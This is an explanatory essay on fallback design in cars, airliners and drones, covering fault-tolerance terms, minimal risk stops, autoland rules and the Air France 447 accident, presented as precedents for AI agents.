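# Fallbacks in automated driving and aviation: safe stops, degraded modes and handovers as precedents for AI agents

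## What a fallback is, and when stopping is safe

A fallback is what a system, or the person responsible for it, does when normal operation cannot continue. The machine can stop, carry on with reduced ability, or give control to a person. Engineers have to choose among these options before the machine goes into service, because a failure leaves little time to think. Aviation has decades of experience with such choices, and automated driving has added much more in recent years. People who build AI agents, programs that use software to carry out tasks for someone, now have to make the same choices.

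Choosing a fallback is harder for some machines than for others. A lift that loses power stops because springs press its brake closed and only an electric current holds it open. The passengers then wait until someone comes for them. A car whose main computer fails on a motorway can also stop, but other drivers don't expect a stationary car there. An airliner that loses a vital computer at cruising altitude cannot stop and has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

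Even the lift needs a qualification. In a burning building, a cabin stuck between two floors is a trap.

### What a machine does after a fault

Engineers long used their terms for these differences loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) reviewed the automotive literature and found that some writers used "fail-operational" for a system that keeps its full function after a fault, and others for one that keeps just enough function to reach a halt. Their own definitions start from the *safe state*, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. They then classify systems by whether they still do their job after a fault, and whether they do it as well as a fault-free system should.

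A system is *fail-safe* if, after a fault, it gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it remains safe, as the lift does. A *fail-degraded* system stays safe and keeps its function at reduced performance, like a combustion engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly. A *fail-operational* system keeps its function at or above its specified performance, usually because its designers have built everything three times. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Boeing 777's flight controls, in which three redundant channels feed a voter. Aviation also has *fail-passive* landing systems, which disconnect after a fault without upsetting the flight path and leave the landing to the pilot. A system that cannot keep to a safe state is *fail-unsafe*.

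Stolte and colleagues put this in symbols. For a combination of faults *f*, they set *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing it, and −1 otherwise. Where *o(f)* = 1, they compare the performance still available with the nominal level. The system is fail-operational for *f* if its available performance is at least nominal, and fail-degraded if it is lower.

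Because the label is defined "for *f*", it applies to a system together with particular faults, and a single unhandled combination of faults makes a blanket claim about the whole system false. The label also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. One of the paper's examples is a steering system with no mechanical link to the steering wheel, in which two electric motors push the steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, it stops applying torque, so motor A itself is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the specified torque, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only part of it, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If motor B cannot supply even that much, motor A's orderly shutdown leaves the car fail-unsafe, because shutting down a component is safe only if the rest of the system can cope without it.

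These terms cover faults, but a machine may also need a fallback when nothing in it has broken. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists almost 30 reasons an automated car may have to stop itself. They include power failures and software errors, but also fog banks, missing road markings and passengers who behave badly.

### Who provides the fallback in a car

Cars need additional terms because a person may be behind the wheel. Most of these terms come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE is an engineering association that writes vehicle standards.

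The *dynamic driving task* is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it. Choosing the destination is not part of it. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that can do this whole task for as long as it is engaged. An ADS's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

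J3016 has levels from 0 to 5, and the important boundaries for fallbacks are between Levels 2, 3 and 4. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises continually. That person is still the driver and provides the fallback. At Level 3 the ADS does all the driving, but a *fallback-ready user* has to take over, in what is called a *handover*, when the system issues a *request to intervene* or when something in the vehicle has evidently failed. In the table of roles reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the Level 3 user also decides whether and how to stop the car. At Level 4 the ADS has to handle the fallback without that person. SAE International's 2026 revision describes this level as automated driving with "human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

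SAE International (2016) illustrated the difference with two cases. In the first, a Level 3 system made for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the user, who takes the wheel and drives around the wreck without needing to stop. In the second, a driverless Level 4 vehicle in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks at the side of the road and calls for help.

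The boundary is less clear than the two cases suggest. If the Level 3 user does not respond, J3016 provides for a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 edition clarified that some automated fallback is possible at Level 3. The levels also describe the roles that a design assigns to people, not what those people actually do. Under J3016, a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. A car's level therefore indicates who is supposed to provide the fallback, but not whether that person is able to.

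The parked vehicle in SAE's second case has reached a *minimal risk condition* (the UN rules of 2026 use "mitigated" instead of "minimal"). FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. The driving that brings the vehicle to this state is called the *minimal risk manoeuvre*. ISO's standard on such manoeuvres (2024) distinguishes a straight stop, a stop within the lane and a stop on the road shoulder. The right choice depends on the vehicle and the fault. In FAME's examples, a motorway car with a minor sensor fault should move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) might stop on the spot.

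### Degrading in steps

The safety concept of Fu and colleagues has five modes, including intermediate ones between normal driving and an emergency halt. Their car has a main channel, with the full set of sensors and software, and a simpler safety channel, with a few sensors and its own network. Monitors in the two channels check each other.

In *Nominal* mode, the main channel drives and the safety channel stands by. If the safety channel fails, the car has lost only its backup, so it enters *Detour* mode and the main channel drives to the nearest repair shop with no loss of comfort. If a fault appears among the main channel's sensors or driving functions, or the car leaves its ODD, it enters *Comfort Stop*, in which the safety channel takes control and pulls over gently. A fault in the main controller or the main network triggers *Safe Stop*. The safety channel first cuts power to the main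 controller, so that no stray commands reach the brakes or steering, and then pulls over quickly or, if necessary, stops in the lane. The car enters *Emergency Stop* when the safety channel no longer works and the main channel is damaged. The working parts of the main controller then send braking commands, and the car stops as fast as it can without sensing its surroundings.

The modes form only a loose ladder, and no trip passes through all five. From Detour, the car can only drop to Emergency Stop. From Comfort Stop, it can drop to Safe Stop or Emergency Stop, depending on which part fails next. Fu and colleagues describe a series of failures that ends in Emergency Stop. A sensor fails, and then the monitor that should report it fails too. Another layer detects that the monitor is silent and shuts down the affected software, and the car begins a Comfort Stop. The safety channel then fails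 before the car has stopped, so the car makes an Emergency Stop without sensing its surroundings.

Tripling everything, as in the Boeing 777, costs too much for a car, so Fu and colleagues add two cheaper channels that can do less. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out more generally, in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, that the same fault calls for different spare hardware depending on whether the car must keep driving afterwards or only has to stop. Designers therefore have to choose the fallback before they choose the hardware.

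Fu and colleagues tested their scheme by model checking, in which a program examines every state that a model can reach. The final model had over a billion states and met all five safety requirements, one of which is that exactly one healthy component controls the vehicle at any time. An earlier version had failed after more than ten days of computing. The safety channel had found a fault in its sensors and filled the main network with messages about it, so the main controller's command to start the Detour mode could not get through. This version had passed every check when the network could hold one or two waiting messages, and the problem appeared only when it could hold three.

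That is a good argument for checking the logic of a fallback exhaustively, since a road test would probably not have found it. But in their proof, Fu and colleagues assume that monitors always detect the faults, that mode changes are instant and never fail, and that only certain combinations of faults occur. They also assume that a car in Safe Stop or Emergency Stop is immediately in a safe state, which is doubtful if the car is standing in a motorway lane.

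### What a stop costs

Standards writers have disagreed about whether a minimal risk condition is the same as a safe state. Stolte and colleagues point out that the draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault, equates the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 keeps them apart. They favor keeping them apart, and they seem right, because "minimal" only compares the available options, and the best of several bad options can still be bad. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes the minimal risk condition as resting on the idea that less motion means less risk. This is true of collisions a car might cause by driving, but not of those in which another vehicle runs into it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) similarly concludes that a remotely driven car that simply stops, with no assessment of its surroundings,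 may end up at an unacceptable level of risk.

Cars already stop in bad places quite often. Highways England, which then ran England's motorways, recorded more than 40,000 breakdowns a year in live lanes, according to CEDR, the association of European road authorities.

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different degrees of degradation. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) recalls an earlier proposal of the same kind. As Kröger and Brettin summarise the 2021 paper's argument, one can call such a condition acceptable only after weighing how often the stops happen, how risky the position is, and how quickly someone resolves the stop. The risk of reaching the position matters too. *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated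 vehicles* (2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, tells developers to weigh the manoeuvre and the stopping place together and pick the pair with the lowest overall risk.

All this fits into a simple sum. For one stop,

*R* = *M* + *h* × *t*

where *M* is the risk of the manoeuvre, *h* is the hazard per minute at the stopping place, and *t* is the number of minutes until someone resolves the stop, for instance by towing the car away. For a fleet, multiply *R* by the number of stops.

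Measured values for *M* and *h* are hard to find. Kröger and Brettin compare the options for a stranded car without giving real figures for them, so **the numbers in the following example are invented** and only show how the sum behaves.

A car on a motorway loses part of its perception. It can brake to a halt in its lane, or drive slowly for one kilometre to a hard shoulder, which takes two minutes at 30 km/h. In this example, braking in the lane carries a 20 in a million chance of a serious collision, and each minute stopped there adds 50 in a million. Driving to the shoulder with damaged sensors among fast traffic carries a 500 in a million chance, but each minute stopped on the shoulder then adds only 2 in a million.

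| Minutes until someone resolves the stop | Stop in lane | Limp to the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 504 |
| 10 | 520 | 520 |
| 30 | 1,520 | 560 |
| 60 | 3,020 | 620 |

The car should stay in the lane if help will arrive in less than ten minutes, and limp on if help will take longer. This break-even time is the extra risk of the longer manoeuvre divided by the hazard per minute that it saves, here 480 ÷ 48. The car and the fault are the same in the first row and the last, and only the time until help arrives differs.

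The average wait matters most here, and it can be far from the typical wait. Suppose nine stops in ten take three minutes to resolve and the tenth takes an hour and a half. The typical stop is well under the threshold, but the average of 11.7 minutes is over it. A designer who looked only at typical stops would choose the lane, which is the wrong choice across many stops.

The manoeuvre can also go wrong halfway. Kröger and Brettin, discussing remote operators who move stranded cars, mention a lost connection that leaves the car somewhere worse and a fault that makes it swerve into the next lane. Suppose one limp in ten ends in the overtaking lane, where the hazard is 80 millionths a minute. The average hazard after limping rises from 2 millionths a minute to 9.8, and the point at which limping becomes safer than stopping in the lane moves from ten minutes to about twelve. The shift is modest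 because *M* already included most of the risk of limping. On a city street, the hazard of standing in the lane might be 5 millionths a minute instead of 50. With the other original figures unchanged, limping would be safer only after 160 minutes. In reality the limp would also be less dangerous there, and Kröger and Brettin still advise moving a car out of a city traffic lane if the fault allows it.

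The sum has a weakness in that it treats the hazard per minute as constant. A stopped car is probably most dangerous in the first moments, before the traffic behind has adjusted, and Kröger and Brettin warn that a shoulder that was safe at first may not stay so as traffic changes. They also note that a car that starts moving again can confuse drivers who have come to expect it to stand still. Limping at once therefore has a different value of *M* from limping after ten minutes in the lane. Similarly, an operator may be right to leave a fully recovered car on a hard shoulder, because rejoining fast traffic from a standstill can be riskier than waiting.

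Sometimes every option open to an automated car is too risky. Kröger and Brettin suggest that such a car should not have been on that road. They want its makers to draw the ODD so that an acceptable stopping place is always within reach, even if this excludes stretches the system could drive perfectly well. Part of the fallback then happens during route planning, before anything fails.

Across a fleet, halving the number of stops prevents as many collisions as halving the risk of each. With the invented figures, 2,000 in-lane stops a year at ten minutes each lead to about one serious collision a year. This calculation assumes that the stops are independent. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that the danger grows when several vehicles hand over control or stop themselves at about the same time in the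 same area. It proposes that roadside equipment spread these events out and direct cars to safe stopping places. Longer waits are one reason for the added danger. If ten cars stop in their lanes at once and a single crew clears one every ten minutes, the average wait is 55 minutes instead of ten, and the risk per car is more than five times as high.

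## Aircraft that must keep flying: automatic landing and lost control links

An airliner can't pull over and stop as a car can. If something fails during an approach, the crew can break off and climb away, which pilots call a *go-around*, but that only postpones the landing. The aircraft burns fuel in the meantime and may have less working equipment on the next approach. A fallback in flight therefore has to end with a landing, and engineers have developed detailed fallbacks for landing in fog.

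### Landing in fog

In a *Category III* approach, the fog is so thick that an autopilot usually lands the aircraft. Regulators grade visibility by *runway visual range*, the distance a pilot can see along the runway. In the United States, Category III applies when this range is below 1,000 feet (about 300 metres). The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), guidance from the US aviation regulator, ties the permitted visibility to what the landing system can still do after a fault.

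A *fail-passive* system is typically a single autopilot with a monitor. When it fails, it disconnects without disturbing the flight path, but the aircraft can no longer land itself. The pilots must then go around, at any height down to touchdown, unless they judge that landing is safer. Before committing to a landing, they must also be able to see, at the *decision height* (normally no lower than 50 feet), that the aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway. This requires a visual range of at least 600 feet (175 metres). The FAA adds that 600 feet is not enough for landing by eye without guidance, so a crew that loses the autopilot at a height of 60 feet should not count on landing by hand.

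One accepted fail-operational arrangement has three autopilots. If one fails, the other two can complete the landing, and a computer can still compare them. With such a system, the crew need not see the runway before touchdown. The visual range must still be at least 300 feet (75 metres), because the pilots have to steer off the runway and taxi afterwards.

Fail-operational landings generally replace the decision height, which concerns what the pilots can see, with an *alert height*, which concerns what equipment still works. The airline sets the alert height at 200 feet or lower. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew must go around, but if it fails below, the aircraft can land using the remaining equipment.

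| System and fault | Higher on the approach | Below the alert height, or close to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-passive, system fails | Go around, or continue under the rules for better visibility if the weather allows | Go around, unless the pilot judges landing safer |
| Fail-operational, one redundant part fails | Go around | Complete the landing |
| Fail-operational, whole system fails | Go around | Pilot takes over and goes around or lands by hand |

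### The same fault, six seconds later

On a standard three-degree glide path at 140 knots, an aircraft descends about 12 feet a second and passes 200 feet roughly 16 seconds before touchdown. Suppose it has two independent autopilots, either of which can land it. If one fails at 260 feet, the crew goes around, even though the other still works. If the same autopilot had failed six seconds later, at about 190 feet, the aircraft would have landed using the remaining one.

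The difference comes from how the manufacturer proved the system safe. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, issued in May 2026, manufacturers calculate the probability of failure over the descent from 200 feet to touchdown. They must also account for any hidden fault already present at 200 feet. The low probability they calculate depends on the aircraft entering those last 16 seconds with its redundancy intact. The calculation covers a failure at 190 feet, but after a failure at 260 feet the aircraft would reach 200 feet without the redundancy the calculation assumes.

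If each autopilot failed once in 10,000 hours, an invented rate, the chance of a particular one failing during the last 16 seconds would be about 1 in 2.2 million. The chance of both failing in that time would be about 1 in 5 trillion, provided their failures were independent. If one had already failed before the last 16 seconds began, the chance of losing the other and having no working autopilot would be about 1 in 2.2 million, in fog where the pilots may see nothing.

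An aircraft that loses one autopilot at 190 feet also depends on a single autopilot, and its risk over the next 15 seconds is hardly lower than if the failure had come at 260 feet. But with these figures, one of the two autopilots fails in the last 16 seconds on only about one approach in a million. If crews could also continue after earlier failures, many more landings would depend on a single autopilot.

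Going around also becomes more dangerous lower down. An aircraft keeps sinking for a moment after the pilot commands a climb, and the FAA warns that a go-around from very low height can end in contact with the runway. This danger is still small at 190 feet, and airlines can set the alert height anywhere from 200 feet down to about 50, so the exact height is partly a convention. A fixed height is useful because the crew doesn't have to weigh the risks with 16 seconds left.

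Above the alert height, the cockpit displays must also show the crew if the system has degraded from fail-operational to fail-passive. Below that height, the system must suppress this message because the crew no longer needs to act on it, though a total loss of the system still triggers a warning. The FAA does not require airlines to write procedures that force a crew to continue after a failure, so pilots keep their discretion.

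An aircraft whose fail-operational system has already lost a part may still start an approach under the fail-passive rules, with a decision height of 50 feet and better visibility. The crew may not switch to those rules during the approach, and they should go around if the system degrades after the approach has begun. The degraded mode is acceptable only when the pilots have chosen it beforehand and know what they must see and at what height.

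### How rare a failure has to be

The landing rules describe some failures as "extremely remote" and others as "extremely improbable", terms that correspond to numerical probabilities. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which shares its terms with the European regulator EASA, classifies failures by their worst effect and sets a maximum probability for each class.

| Class | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
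|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in margins, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A failure also counts as hazardous if it leaves the pilots so overloaded that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely. A manufacturer therefore can't treat a problem as solved just because the crew takes over, since the workload the failure leaves them with affects how rare it has to be.

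The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of one per 10 million flight hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking the total by adding up every possible failure was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or one per billion flight hours.

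The derivation is rough, and the FAA does not rely on the number alone. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure. Meeting the figure is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency keeps the old values because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe, though that record supports the rules together rather than the number by itself.

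The FAA asks that total loss of the landing system below 200 feet be extremely remote if a warning accompanies it, and extremely improbable if none does. The allowed probability is 100 times as high with a warning because the pilots have a chance to act.

The FAA treats hidden faults separately, which matters for fallbacks because a backup that nobody uses can be broken for months. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a part has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a 2.5-hour flight. Its failure is catastrophic only if a second part has already failed unnoticed. The second part fails about four times in a million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already broken can reach 1 in 250. The combined probability is then one in a billion. The design still fails the FAA's requirements, because the chance that such a hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in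 1,000. Checking the second part every 250 hours would bring the chance down to that limit without changing any hardware.

### Autoland with conscious pilots

Category III landings assume a trained crew in the cockpit. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells an emergency system called Autoland for small aircraft, in case the only pilot collapses. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Autoland also starts by itself if the pilot has not touched the controls for some time or if the cabin loses pressure.

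Autoland then chooses an airport based on factors such as runway length, fuel, terrain and weather, and flies there. Displays and a recorded voice tell the passengers what is happening. Autoland broadcasts the aircraft's position, intended runway and time until landing on the international emergency frequency and the airport's own frequency, which gives controllers time to clear the runway. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a halt and shuts down the engines.

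Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, and the pilots were conscious. A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. According to its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft passed 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Garmin's emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and announced over the radio "pilot incapacitation" and an emergency landing in 19 minutes. The tower controller held other traffic and cleared the King Air to land on any runway, and it landed safely.

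The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the crew left the system engaged because they were in cloud over mountains, in icing conditions, and did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. He also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the Garmin systems, which apparently meant the pilots could not keep the parts they wanted and take over the rest. They watched the system and, he said, were ready to fly the aircraft themselves if it malfunctioned.

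This seems a sensible choice, though the evidence for it is second-hand. The pilots had not spoken publicly, according to AvBrief's editorial *So Who's Really in Charge Here?*. The FAA said only that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system had activated, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The FAA was investigating, according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, said it was still gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*.

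Autoland should probably engage on a loss of pressure without first checking whether the pilots are awake, because people short of oxygen often fail to notice it. If the pilots are well, they can switch the system off, but if it waits for a pilot who has passed out, everyone on board may die. The radio message is harder to defend, because it stated as fact that the pilots were incapacitated, which the system had only inferred from the loss of pressure. Buffalo River had to correct the reports that followed. The message did give the correct landing place and time, which mattered most to the controllers.

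Another pilot in the area heard someone in the King Air report on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask, that the aircraft had lost pressure. But the tower treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio. This did no harm, because the controllers would have cleared the runway either way. It might have mattered if the crew had taken over and chosen to go elsewhere.

Garmin (2026) announced that more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, up from the 1,700 it had reported after the Colorado landing. In *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, Daleo (2026) still counted only one real activation. One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, because it would not be very surprising even from a system that worked only one time in ten. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to rest mainly on testing and certification, which continue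 for new aircraft types. Ryan (2026) reported in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that the FAA and EASA had approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO in September 2026.

### When a drone loses its link

A drone's pilot controls it by radio from the ground. If the link fails, nobody can take over, so the drone has to carry its instructions with it. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA study of lost command links, describes these instructions as rules or routes programmed into the aircraft. *Lost Link*, from the training site CFI Notebook, says a plan should contain at least a route, points at which to circle, altitudes, communications procedures, and places to end the flight deliberately if the operator cannot recover the aircraft.

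When a drone loses its control link, it can loiter, return or land. Loitering gives the link time to come back, which it often does, but uses up battery or fuel and occupies airspace. Returning takes the drone to a place the operator knows, provided it has enough energy and the route is clear. Landing at once ends the flight soonest, but on ground that nobody may have checked. The best choice changes during the flight, much as it does around the alert height in an automatic landing. A drone can circle for a few minutes on a full battery but has to land when the battery is nearly empty.

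CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* gives British accident investigators' findings on a police drone that crashed during an automatic landing in Poole, in southern England. Shortly after take-off, one of the drone's two batteries disconnected, which restricted its maximum speed. At 400 feet, the wind was stronger than forecast and exceeded that speed. The drone drifted out of the pilot's sight, and then the control link failed. When the remaining charge ran low, the drone began landing automatically, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a balcony with damaged propellers.

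Each automatic response makes sense alone, since a drone on one battery should probably fly more gently and one that is about to run out of power should land before it falls. Together they made the drone land in a residential area, where the wind had carried it. The battery level was also a poor trigger for landing. The drone was in trouble once the wind was faster than it could fly. It was still in sight then and had more charge left, so landing at that point would have given the pilot some control over where it came down.

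Some fallbacks also depend on preparation that nobody has checked. AAIB's *Parrot Anafi USA* describes another drone supporting a police search. The pilot worried about losing sight of the drone and tried to make it return home, but it had not picked up a GPS signal before the flight and so had never recorded its home position. The return function did nothing, the link dropped, and the drone drifted away. This is the same problem as the FAA's hidden fault, because the backup had been unavailable since take-off and the pilot found out only when he needed it. A drone launched from a ship can have a related problem, because the recorded take-off point may be open water if the ship has moved.

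When a drone loses its control link, controllers can keep other aircraft out of its way only if they know what it will do, and the FAA has studied how long they need to respond. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project for the research organisation MITRE, noted that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made drones harder to predict, and argued for a standard. Some drones automatically switch their transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft on radar, to code 7400 when the link fails. Older ones may send 7600, the general code for a radio failure. These codes alert the controller to a problem but don't show whether the drone is about to circle, turn for home or descend, so the controller needs the plan before the flight begins.

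## Air France 447: degraded flight controls and an unprepared crew

On most airliners, the crew is the last fallback when the automatic systems can no longer fly the aircraft, and regulators certify them on the assumption that the pilots will cope. On 1 June 2009, the automatic systems of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, handed control to the pilots. The fault that caused the handover lasted about a minute. Less than four and a half minutes after the handover, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

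The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. The BEA waited 23 months for the flight recorders, which lay 3,900 metres underwater.

### What the control laws protect against

When an A330 pilot moves the sidestick, computers convert its electrical signals into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus calls the rules for this conversion *control laws*. In *normal law*, the computers also keep the aircraft within set limits, whatever the pilot does with the stick.

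The most important limit here is on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a maximum, beyond which lift falls and the wing has *stalled*. The aircraft then sinks until the pilot lowers the nose. In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

| Law | Stick forward or back | Stick to the side | Protection |
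|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor (lift divided by weight, felt as g-force) | Commands a rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, high speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Commands a load factor | Commands a rate of roll | Fewer limits, and a stall warning in place of the limit on angle of attack |
| Alternate 2 | Commands a load factor | Moves the roll surfaces directly | Fewer limits, and a stall warning in place of the limit on angle of attack |
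| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | Stall warning only |

Normal law depends on a reliable airspeed. The A330 has three independent speed measurements, and the flight control computers use the middle value. If one speed drifts too far from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers discard both and the aircraft drops to alternate 2 law. It also drops to alternate 2 if the speed the computers are using falls by more than 30 knots within one second. Other faults in the flight control system can also lead to alternate or direct law.

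When the change occurs, a central display shows "PROT LOST", a red flag appears beside the speed scale, and amber crosses appear on the pilots' main displays. The message is imprecise because the load factor limit still applies in alternate law. The crew also has little indication of which version of alternate law is active.

Alternate law also makes it harder for pilots to feel a stall coming. On a conventional aircraft that is losing speed, the pilot has to keep pulling back to hold the nose up. On an A330 in alternate law, the pilot doesn't have to do this, and if thrust is too low, the aircraft can slow down and stall with nobody touching the stick. The certification authorities had accepted this lack of feel because the flight control protections normally prevent a stall. The version of alternate law that flight 447 entered did not have those protections.

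Considered apart from the crew, these flight controls are fail-degraded when airspeed data is lost, because they still work but with fewer protections. The aircraft's safety then depends on the pilot flying.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain went to rest at 2:02 (all times are UTC), leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one in the right seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. The one in the left seat, who was monitoring, had 4,479.

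At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the *pitot probes*, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that the computers can calculate airspeed. A blocked probe gives a falsely low speed. The flight controls changed to alternate 2, a gust tipped the aircraft to the right, and the pilot flying said "I have the controls". He countered the roll with large sideways stick movements and also pulled the nose up.

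The iced probes had also made the displayed altitude wrong. On this model, the computers correct the measured altitude for speed, so the false speed made the aircraft appear to have dropped about 300 feet. The BEA thinks the pilot may have been trying to regain that height.

At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds". The nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate it could reach only by losing speed. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

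At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning began sounding continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and raised the nose again, and the aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet. Around 15 seconds after the warning began, all three displayed speeds agreed again, at 185 knots. The original fault was over and both engines were working normally, but the aircraft was stalling.

At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, and the other pilot took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned five seconds later. By then the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The BEA doubts that even a crew who understood the situation could have recovered from there. The pilots said they had no valid displays, and the two at the controls sometimes moved their sticks at the same time. The recordings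 stop at 2:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees up.

The aircraft had been flyable throughout the first minute. The BEA simulated the flight up to 2:10:54 and found that, without any input from the pilot, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but hardly changed its pitch or altitude. The pilots would have needed only to make small corrections to keep the wings level and, before long, to add thrust, because the automatic thrust had locked at a setting too low for level flight.

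### A warning that needed the failed probes

In alternate law, the stall warning is the main remaining defence against a stall, but it depended on the same probes whose failure had triggered alternate law.

The stall warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, which is lower at high speed. At 2:10:10, five seconds after the handover, the pilot's first pull on the stick set it off. With correct speed readings, it would have sounded for about five seconds and, after a short gap, for another two. The false readings raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, so the crew heard only two fragments, the longer lasting about a second, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?"

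The failure after 2:11:42 was worse, because the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was fully stalled. The angle-of-attack sensors need a good airflow, so to prevent false alarms the designers had the computers ignore them whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. In the deep stall, air struck the aircraft from well below, and the forward-facing probes registered very little of it. The measured speeds therefore fell below 60 knots, although the last recorded figures give a speed of about 150 knots along the downward path, without accounting for wind.

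About 30 seconds after the captain returned, the pilot flying lowered the nose. This was the correct action, but as the measured speeds rose, the sensor readings became valid and the stall warning started again. The warning restarted ten times before the crash. On at least two occasions, according to the BEA, the pilot flying responded by pulling back on the stick, which was the wrong action, and the warning stopped.

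This flaw probably made a late recovery less likely, but it does not explain the stall. Between 2:10:51 and the captain's return, the stall warning sounded correctly and continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

### Why the crew did not understand

The BEA treats the pilots' surprise as normal. They were cruising at night with little manual flying to do, and the first sign of trouble was the loud disconnection of the autopilot, not the change in the speed display. The pilot flying was already uneasy about the storms ahead. Startle can explain his first sharp pull on the stick. The BEA finds it much harder to explain why he kept pulling, and offers several possibilities, including a fixation on the roll and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

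The cockpit displays and alerts were little help to the crew in diagnosing the problem. The flight control computers' monitor for blocked pitot probes had worked, but the central display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning.

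The *flight directors*, bars on each pilot's display that show where to point the nose, vanished when the speeds disagreed. They came back by themselves when two speeds matched, whereas the autopilot stays off until a pilot presses a button. When the bars returned, they had switched from holding the cruising altitude to holding a rate of climb, at first 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. For most of the 54 seconds in which the stall warning was sounding, the bars were set for a climb, and the pilot flying seems to have followed them.

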